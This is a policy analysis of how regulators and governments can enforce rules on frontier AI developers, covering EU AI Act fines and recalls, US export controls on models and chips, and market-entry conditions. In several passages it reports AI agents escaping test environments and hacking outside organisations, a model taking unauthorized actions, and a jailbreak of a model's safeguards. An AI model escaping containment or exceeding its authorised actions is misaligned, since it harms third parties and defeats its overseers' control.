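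For AI developers, the enforcement ladder starts with a private warning, then rises through published criticism, binding changes, a fine and suspension to withdrawal of the model. The table is a judgement of where each body stood on this ladder in early December 2026.

| Body | Highest rung within its powers | Highest rung publicly used over a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, CAISI and METR | Published criticism | Published criticism |
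| AI Office, acting for the Commission | Withdrawal or recall | None; it has sent requests for information |
| California's attorney general | Fine | None |
| New York's attorney general | Fine, from January 2027 | None |
| FTC | Binding changes, occasionally including deletion of a model | None; it has an investigation open |
| US Commerce Department | Suspension, through export controls | Suspension |
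| China's CAC | Suspension of a public service | Unknown |
| The developer, over its own models | Withdrawal | Shelving a model before release |

### From a conversation to a recall

The AI Office has the most complete set of escalating enforcement steps of any regulator in the table. It prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Commission's *Article 93* and Article 101 of the AI Act set out the steps that can follow.

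1. *Structured dialogue.* The office may discuss its concerns with the provider before the Commission demands anything.
2. *Binding commitments.* If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the matter there.
3. *Required measures.* The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties. It can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
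4. *Restriction, withdrawal or recall.* The Commission can request that the provider limit the model's availability or take it off the market.
5. *Fines.* The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

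The Commission doesn't have to follow this order. Article 93 speaks of "requests", but the threat of a fine makes them closer to orders.

The Commission's power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54, which apply to model providers generally, but not Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must therefore evaluate the model first, which takes time and testers. It could skip the evaluation and restrict the model, but that is much more drastic. It can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55.

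Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It must impose the fine within five years of the end of the conduct being penalised. Under the Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026, steps such as a request for information restart the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

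The same regulation gives the Commission a much faster power. In an urgent case, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs to find only that the provider appears to have broken the Act (a prima facie finding) and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. This is the EU's clearest power to stop a launch. A company might challenge it, because the Act told the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and a ban on a launch is arguably more than a procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict models.

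The European Commission's text of Article 101 doesn't support Christoph's lower maximum fine for refusing information, which probably comes from Article 99. Sorena's compliance guide, *Penalties and fines*, lists 1% of turnover or €7.5 million under Article 99, in a separate scale of fines for other companies and conduct. *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, also applies the 3% limit to model providers that refuse information.

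A developer can face a larger fine over a product than over the model inside it. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that the maximum fine is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, and that national authorities and the AI Office share enforcement.

### An investigation, but no proceedings yet

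In October 2026 the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both companies, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission had not opened the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. There was no public record of preliminary findings, binding commitments, required measures or a fine against any model provider.

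Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected the Commission to open proceedings in December or January. The Commission would then have to explain why a law that exempts research covers models that are still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an Italian news report, said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents might show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

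The official's argument is easier to defend because it relies on damage outside the laboratory. It would also explain why, as Bloomberg reports, the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. The broader argument would give the office much more influence over how companies run their research, but a court would have more reason to reject that argument.

### How long a fine might take

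The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, is the closest precedent, as Christoph argues. The Commission opened its first DSA case, against the social network X, on 18 December 2023. It issued preliminary findings almost seven months later, on 12 July 2024, and imposed the first DSA fine, of €120 million, on 5 December 2025, just under two years after opening the case.

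If the Commission opens a case against an AI developer in January 2027 and matches the pace of its DSA case, it will issue preliminary findings around August 2027 and a fine around the end of 2028. This forecast is weak because it relies on a single case. Christoph notes that an AI case could take longer, since the DSA team had more staff and years of experience in competition law. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already disclosed many of the facts, which could make it faster.

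Commitments can be much quicker than fines. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards in the EU. TikTok suspended them two days later. It then promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August, 105 days after opening the case. Ayres and Braithwaite expected enforcement to work this way, with a credible threat leading to an agreement. For a model that its developer may replace within months, an agreement like this would be more useful than a fine two years later.

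### State penalties, the FTC and private lawsuits

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Under New York's RAISE Act, the limits will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set them at $10 million and $30 million.

These amounts are small for a frontier developer unless courts count many violations. If a company leaves a false risk report on its website for 100 days, a court could treat this as one violation or possibly as many, which would greatly change the maximum penalty. Neither law specifically empowers the attorney general to take a model off the market. A state may have a better option in its general consumer-protection law, which usually lets it ask a court to stop a deceptive practice.

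The FTC, the federal consumer-protection and competition agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC official confirmed the investigation to Reuters on 30 September 2026, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. The investigation doesn't mean that the FTC has found wrongdoing.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, such as a false claim about safety testing. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead it obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. An order can also force a company to delete a model, as in 2021, when the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had built with customers' photos. But that case was about misused data, and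 the FTC would need a new argument to remove a frontier model because it was dangerous.

Private lawsuits can cost a developer serious money without a regulator's help. The largest known payment is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That case concerned copyright, and the settlement left Anthropic's models on the market. A person harmed by an unsafe model would have to prove what caused the harm, which may be difficult if the evidence is on the developer's servers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't let members of the public sue developers for breaching their safety duties.

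### An illustration of deterrence

An imaginary developer with annual turnover of €40 billion could delay a new model to finish its safety work, or release it now and risk a penalty. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of annual turnover, which is €1.2 billion for this developer. If the chance of receiving that fine is 10%, its expected cost is €120 million, compared with monthly turnover of about €3.3 billion.

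The table compares that fine with a fixed penalty of $1 million (treated as €1 million for simplicity) and with losing, for one year, a market that accounts for 20% of turnover. It assumes a 10% chance of each of the three.

| Sanction | Full cost | Expected cost | Expected cost as a share of one month's turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum AI Act fine | €1.2 billion | €120 million | 3.6% |
| Fixed penalty | €1 million | €100,000 | 0.003% |
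| Loss of the market for a year | €8 billion | €800 million | 24% |

The expected fine alone would not make waiting worthwhile if a month's delay would reduce that month's turnover by more than 3.6%. The firm takes in the full fixed penalty about every 13 minutes. Losing the EU market is a much stronger deterrent, since less than two months without it would cost as much in sales as the maximum fine. An interim order keeping the model out of the EU, even a short one, might therefore deter the firm more than a fine.

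The table overstates the cost of delay and exclusion, because turnover isn't profit and a firm that makes fewer sales also spends less on computing power. A fine brings no such saving, and it may also tie up lawyers and executives for years and drive away customers through bad publicity. The 10% is invented. The real figure depends on whether the regulator can detect the breach, prove it and win in court, and few regulators impose the maximum fine. A fine paid two years later also costs less than one paid now. These corrections probably wouldn't change the ranking of the three sanctions, because the gaps between them are so large.

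### Who has stopped or delayed a model

The strongest example of a government stopping a frontier model is a private letter that the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, used export-control powers to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. It required a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security before any foreign person, inside or outside the US, could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which cites an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

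The US government's order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 did not mention American users, but it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to ensure compliance, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

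The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. A trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities found in the demonstration were all minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said the letter gave no details of the security concern.

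The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Neither side explained what had changed technically, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspension made the model safer. The suspension did give the government some influence over later models, because Anthropic agreed to work with it on "protocols and standards" for them (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

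They also report doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk, so it was willing to fight the government in court, but on Fable it complied and negotiated. Even a successful lawsuit might have taken longer than 18 days.

OpenAI agreed to the White House's request to limit GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted, and Ghaffary and Eastland connect the two events. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen the government restrict a competitor's models. If this influenced its decision, the case supports Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that the threat of severe sanctions encourages cooperation. It doesn't support their preference for starting gently, because the Commerce Department went almost straight to the most severe sanction, without a published rule specifying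 what would trigger a suspension.

Governments have also stopped AI services under older laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks.

The other recent delays were the developers' own decisions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, so the decision withheld one version but delayed the series only briefly.

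Anthropic's delay came earlier in development. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and did not affect models already on sale. Anthropic also postponed some product launches, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. All of this rests on the company's word, and outsiders don't know whether the training would otherwise have started on time.

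| Model or service | Who decided | Basis | Length of delay or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | Data protection law | About four weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Export controls | 18 days, with some access to Mythos restored earlier |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, after a White House request | No known legal order | Limited first release |
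| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Internal tests | Never released as planned; successor out by early December |
| Anthropic's next frontier model | Anthropic | Its own safety standards | At least six weeks, before training |

In these cases, governments acted on finished models, and only the developers, who are the first to know about a model, held back training. OpenAI and Anthropic had also both paused some training in the summer (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

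None of the government interventions in the table used a law written for frontier AI. The bodies with such laws had not yet stopped anything, though the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants regulators to be able to block commercial releases, internal use and training when the risks are unacceptable. Those powers would be much broader than the ones the Commerce Department used in June.

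A developer's willingness to delay also has limits. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies have slowed some of their work but neither is stopping. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The same competition would make it much harder for a company to choose a six-month delay by itself.

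The ratings below cover enforcement against frontier developers, again leaving capacity aside. They omit the developers, because the scale measures leverage over somebody else.

| Body | Formal power | Demonstrated use | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| US Commerce Department | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| California's attorney general | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| FTC | 2 | 0 | 1 |

All four get 2 for formal power, but for different reasons. The AI Office's authority over models in testing is disputed, and it is unclear how far export controls can regulate access to a model. California's penalties are small, and the FTC usually can't fine a first offence. The FTC gets only 1 for durability because its chairman serves on the president's Super Intelligence Force, and the White House could press him to drop the investigation.

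## Export controls: leverage through the supply of chips

The US Commerce Department normally uses export controls on AI to restrict who can buy advanced chips. In June 2026, it took the unusual step of using them to suspend two of Anthropic's models.

Chips are a chokepoint because each stage of production depends on very few companies. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips on the open market. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, including Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the current dispute with China. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Huawei designs Chinese alternatives, but its manufacturers can't buy ASML's best equipment. Chips are also easier to control than models, which people can copy over the internet.

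### Four legal tools

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has four main tools.

- *Performance thresholds* determine which chips need a licence. BIS measures a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. The H200 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.
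- *Licences* let BIS decide on individual sales. It may consider applications case by case or apply a "presumption of denial", which means that it normally refuses.
- *The Entity List* names foreign organisations that need a licence even for goods that others can buy freely. In late November 2026 the US listed Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, according to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news report.
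- *The foreign direct product rule* extends US law to some foreign goods that depend on American technology. TSMC uses American software and machines, so BIS can require a licence for a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to a Chinese company. The chip remains under US control after someone builds it into a foreign server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

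Any threshold encourages companies to design products just below it. Nvidia did this after the first major controls in October 2022, and BIS tightened the rules a year later. BIS can tighten or loosen its rules quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to consult before making a rule.

### What Nvidia may sell, and what China lets in

BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences to sell the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for sales that meet certain conditions.

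- The chip's TPP must be below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips are too powerful.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of shipments to American customers for use in the US, and exports must not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the US.
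- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the US, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the US to reach China. The US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the country, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. This route has a legal advantage because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports.

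BIS can set strict conditions on paper and still apply them loosely. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the official who oversees BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia also consulted Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the Chinese buyers, about the proposed terms. It is unclear whether their views had any effect, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

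The number of chips that have reached China is also uncertain. The main figures come from the Romanian report, a Reuters investigation carried in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, and Nvidia's results, described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 900,000 | Nvidia and AMD chips that the US approved for Chinese companies, December 2025 to May 2026 | Data from a House of Representatives committee |
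| About 600,000 | H200s waiting in Hong Kong in early November | Two unnamed sources |
| Under 200,000 | H200s that Chinese officials might approve for import | Press report from July |
| About 10,000 each | H200s that several large Chinese internet companies had received | One unnamed source |
| $2.4 billion | Nvidia's licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China, August to October | Nvidia |

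These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the estimated 600,000 chips stockpiled in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, while the $2.4 billion in sales would buy only about 80,000. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, so earlier sales can't account for the difference. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the stockpile estimate may be too high. The sales figure fits the reported deliveries better, although *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) notes that this figure covers more than H200s.

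Chinese officials also want to limit imports, to make companies less dependent on American technology. By August they were approving H200 imports case by case. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. This may explain the stockpile. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips can be stored there, whereas a Chinese company seeking to install them in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial.

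On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s and related chips to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had already largely refused deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). So for much of 2026, Chinese officials did more than BIS to limit how many H200s reached the mainland.

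Congress may soon restrict BIS's discretion. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who say congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also let Congress block licences. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips, and the Match Act would put pressure on allied countries. None of the three was law in the first week of December.

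### What a licence for 100,000 chips is worth

A licence's value to a developer depends on how much training it makes possible. Suppose BIS lets a Chinese company buy 100,000 H200s and the company uses all of them for one training run of 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the company achieves 40% of that in practice. The total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

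Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is among the largest published estimates of training compute. The company with the licence could perform that many operations in about 145 days. Developers now publish few such figures, so newer models may have used much more.

The table repeats the calculation for other quantities of chips. The GPT-4 estimate also comes from Epoch. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is calculated from its published size and training data.

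| H200s | Why this number matters | Operations in 90 days | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | Roughly the limit for renting to Chinese companies without a licence | 2 × 10²⁴ | About 70% of DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10,000 | Reported deliveries to each of several companies | 3 × 10²⁵ | About 1.5 times GPT-4 |
| 100,000 | The licence in the example | 3 × 10²⁶ | About 60% of Grok 4 |
| 600,000 | Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 2 × 10²⁷ | Almost four times Grok 4 |

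The calculation assumes that the chips are in one place or have very fast connections, that few of them fail, and that the company has enough electricity, which would be roughly 140 megawatts for 100,000 H200s. It also assumes that the company uses the chips for nothing else, although developers need many for experiments and for serving customers. Doing some of the training with 8-bit numbers could raise the total, because the H200 handles those about twice as fast.

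The licence is worth less if the company has alternatives. If it could get the equivalent of 60,000 H200s from Huawei or by renting abroad, a refusal would reduce its planned computing power by 40%, assuming it couldn't use both sources at once.

### Rented computers and smuggled chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could often rent them in another country. For example, Megaspeed didn't need a licence to buy advanced chips for its data centres in Singapore. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

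The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is the full power of about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If a data centre won't give the supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer that trains or provides models for a Chinese company.

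Most advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month.

The limit on renting applies to each data centre or group of linked ones. A Chinese company might therefore rent slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model but could work well for running models for customers. The rule also exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, and BIS may find it hard to tell whether a customer is using rented chips for something else.

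BIS's authority over rented computing is open to challenge. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to give it this authority, but Congress hasn't passed the bill, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. A data centre operator with a good legal case may still comply, because it will need more American chips later.

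Smuggling is harder to measure. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, alleging that they diverted about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If all of it were eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, that would be about 67,000 chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, but its estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

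Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, according to a congressman's account in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Nvidia plans to check the location of chips at some overseas cloud customers. These checks would help find chips that have moved, but they would not detect a Chinese company renting chips that remain in their declared location.

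### Models and American developers

BIS can use the number of chips a developer has to estimate what models it could train, but not to determine which models it did train or whether they are safe. A licence could require the buyer to disclose test results, but the published H200 conditions require information only about the chips and who uses them.

Chip controls also give BIS little leverage over American developers, which can buy chips at home without an export licence. Its strongest known action against an American developer, the June letter to Anthropic, didn't involve chips.

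No standing US rule specifically controls the export of model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, created such a control. It covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026. BIS can still try to restrict a particular model by letter, as the June case shows, but a developer can't look up in advance which models need a licence.

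### Allies, Taiwan and rare earths

American chip controls would be much weaker without controls on the machines that make chips, and several of the most important machines come from the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Since 2023 it has also required licences for some older models, and Japan has controlled 23 types of chipmaking equipment. ASML can still sell less advanced machines to China, and it expects the country to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, Eastland reports. The Match Act would press allies to stop their companies from servicing some machines already in China, which would cost companies like ASML money. BIS could instead use the foreign direct product rule to try to force the companies to stop, but it might lose their governments' cooperation.

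Taiwan's role is different because American developers depend on TSMC as well. If a war or blockade stopped production there, the US would lose its main supply of advanced chips and its ability to deny them to China. BIS also relies on TSMC to check who TSMC's customers are. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. The November rule makes it harder for manufacturers to accept such a designer's word about what a chip is for.

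China has its own chokepoint in rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and other components. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Its October 2025 controls covered some foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as US controls do for chips. China suspended those controls after a summit with Trump and has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports. The trade truce expires the same day.

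| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths, since April 2025 | In force |
| Controls on five more rare earths and some foreign products, from October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, from December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |

Exporters still need licences for gallium, germanium and antimony, and a separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

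This counter-leverage has already had an effect. As part of the truce, BIS agreed in November 2025 to suspend for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed ones. China's commerce ministry has now promised unspecified countermeasures against the rule on rented computing. Ending the rare-earth suspensions would be an obvious option, but would probably end the truce.

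On the 0–3 scale, BIS scores 2 for formal power over Chinese developers' access to computing power, because its authority over renting computing power is doubtful. It scores 2 for demonstrated use, because it has repeatedly restricted sales but companies have found ways around the controls. It also scores 2 for durability, because its leverage would survive a dispute with Nvidia, but a president could trade the controls away or an ally could stop cooperating. The AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for a president to trade the controls away, but it wouldn't make BIS less dependent on allies.

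### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The best evidence that export controls have restricted China's supply of advanced chips is what Chinese companies will pay for American ones. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier, CNA reports. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. H200 prices are weaker evidence than Blackwell prices, though, because the US permits H200 sales and Chinese officials have held up the imports.

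Chinese developers have also adapted. AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, which would be unlikely if a chip shortage were crippling their developers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that the rules allow, and James argues that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market. Huang's main argument against the controls is that they give Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. That is now a weaker reason to sell H200s, because Chinese officials are protecting the market themselves.

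Both accounts could be true. A company that learns to train efficiently with fewer chips has adapted, but it might have built a better model with more. Measuring the effect of the controls requires comparing what Chinese developers did with what they would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe directly.

Reliable figures on the chips used for each leading Chinese model would help to separate the two readings, by showing whether its developer had managed with little computing power or had rented or smuggled what it needed. If most of the computing was rented, the small gap with American models would be better evidence about the old loophole than about the effect of closing it.

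The February 2027 deadline for data centres offers a test of whether Chinese developers have adapted to export controls. If they depend on rented American chips and BIS enforces the rule, their next large models should arrive late, or the gap with American models should grow over the following year. If neither happens, the case that they have adapted will be much stronger. Researchers would need BIS to publish how many licences it grants, since generous licensing would also keep the gap small. They would also have to allow for delays by American developers, such as Anthropic's postponement of its next training run, which could narrow the gap without any progress in China.

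## Reach across borders: markets, home governments and international bodies

Few governments control a chokepoint such as the supply of advanced chips. The rest can still influence a foreign developer by setting conditions for selling in their market or by making agreements with other states. The developer's home government has power over the company that other governments lack, so its wishes also affect what foreigners get from the company.

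| Route | Who can use it | What a developer loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market entry | Governments with large markets, chiefly the EU and China | A fine or, at worst, all its sales there |
| The home government's hold | The US over OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; China over DeepSeek, Alibaba and others | Possibly its foreign customers, public contracts and political goodwill; in China, its permission to operate |
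| Agreement among states | International bodies and groupings | Nothing, until a state turns the agreement into law or pressure of its own |

### Who the AI Act covers

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This includes a company that sells European customers access to a model on an American server. Before placing a model on the market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the model's documentation available to the AI Office. Free open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

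The Act reaches further for AI systems, the products built on models, because it also covers a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. An example is an American firm that uses AI to rank job applicants for a German client. That rule doesn't extend to models, so a developer can avoid the duties on models by staying out of the EU market. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, if a developer clearly rules out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties.

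Other governments could also set conditions for entering their markets. In ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Stuart Harvey, the head of a British data company, suggests that the UK make transparency a condition of operating there. Britain is the third-largest AI market after the US and China, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. However, a developer would lose much less by leaving Britain than by leaving the EU.

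### Bradford's five conditions

EU rules sometimes change what companies do outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the *Brussels Effect*. In its *de facto* form, a company follows EU rules everywhere because that is easier than running two versions of a product. In its *de jure* form, other governments copy the rules. *The Brussels Effect* (2020), her book, gives five conditions for EU rules to spread through companies, and frontier models meet some of them better than others.

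1. *Market size.* The EU has about 450 million fairly rich consumers. Developers that delayed products there have usually launched them later, which suggests that the market is worth some trouble.
2. *Regulatory capacity.* The regulator needs the expertise and the sanctions to enforce its rules. The AI Office has had the sanctions since August 2026 but hasn't yet used them, so this condition is only partly met.
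3. *Strict rules.* A company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others too. The AI Act asks more of frontier developers than California does, but China's review before launch is stricter about what a chatbot may say. In June 2026 Washington stopped a model outright, which the EU has never done.
4. *Targets that cannot move.* The Act depends on where the customers are, so a developer can't escape it by moving its headquarters. It could move its research, but the Act largely exempts research anyway.
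5. *Products that cannot be split by region.* If a company can cheaply make a European version, it has little reason to apply EU rules elsewhere. This condition is the weakest for AI, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch features on and off by country.

Several companies have already treated Europe separately.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
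| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Arrived in July, almost four months after its first release | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024–25 | Reached iPhones about five months late | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images, from 2024 | Meta's licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | Regulation that Meta called unpredictable |

These cases are good evidence that companies can split AI products by region, but they don't show much about the AI Act, because its duties on model providers didn't apply until August 2025 and the first two disputes were about other laws.

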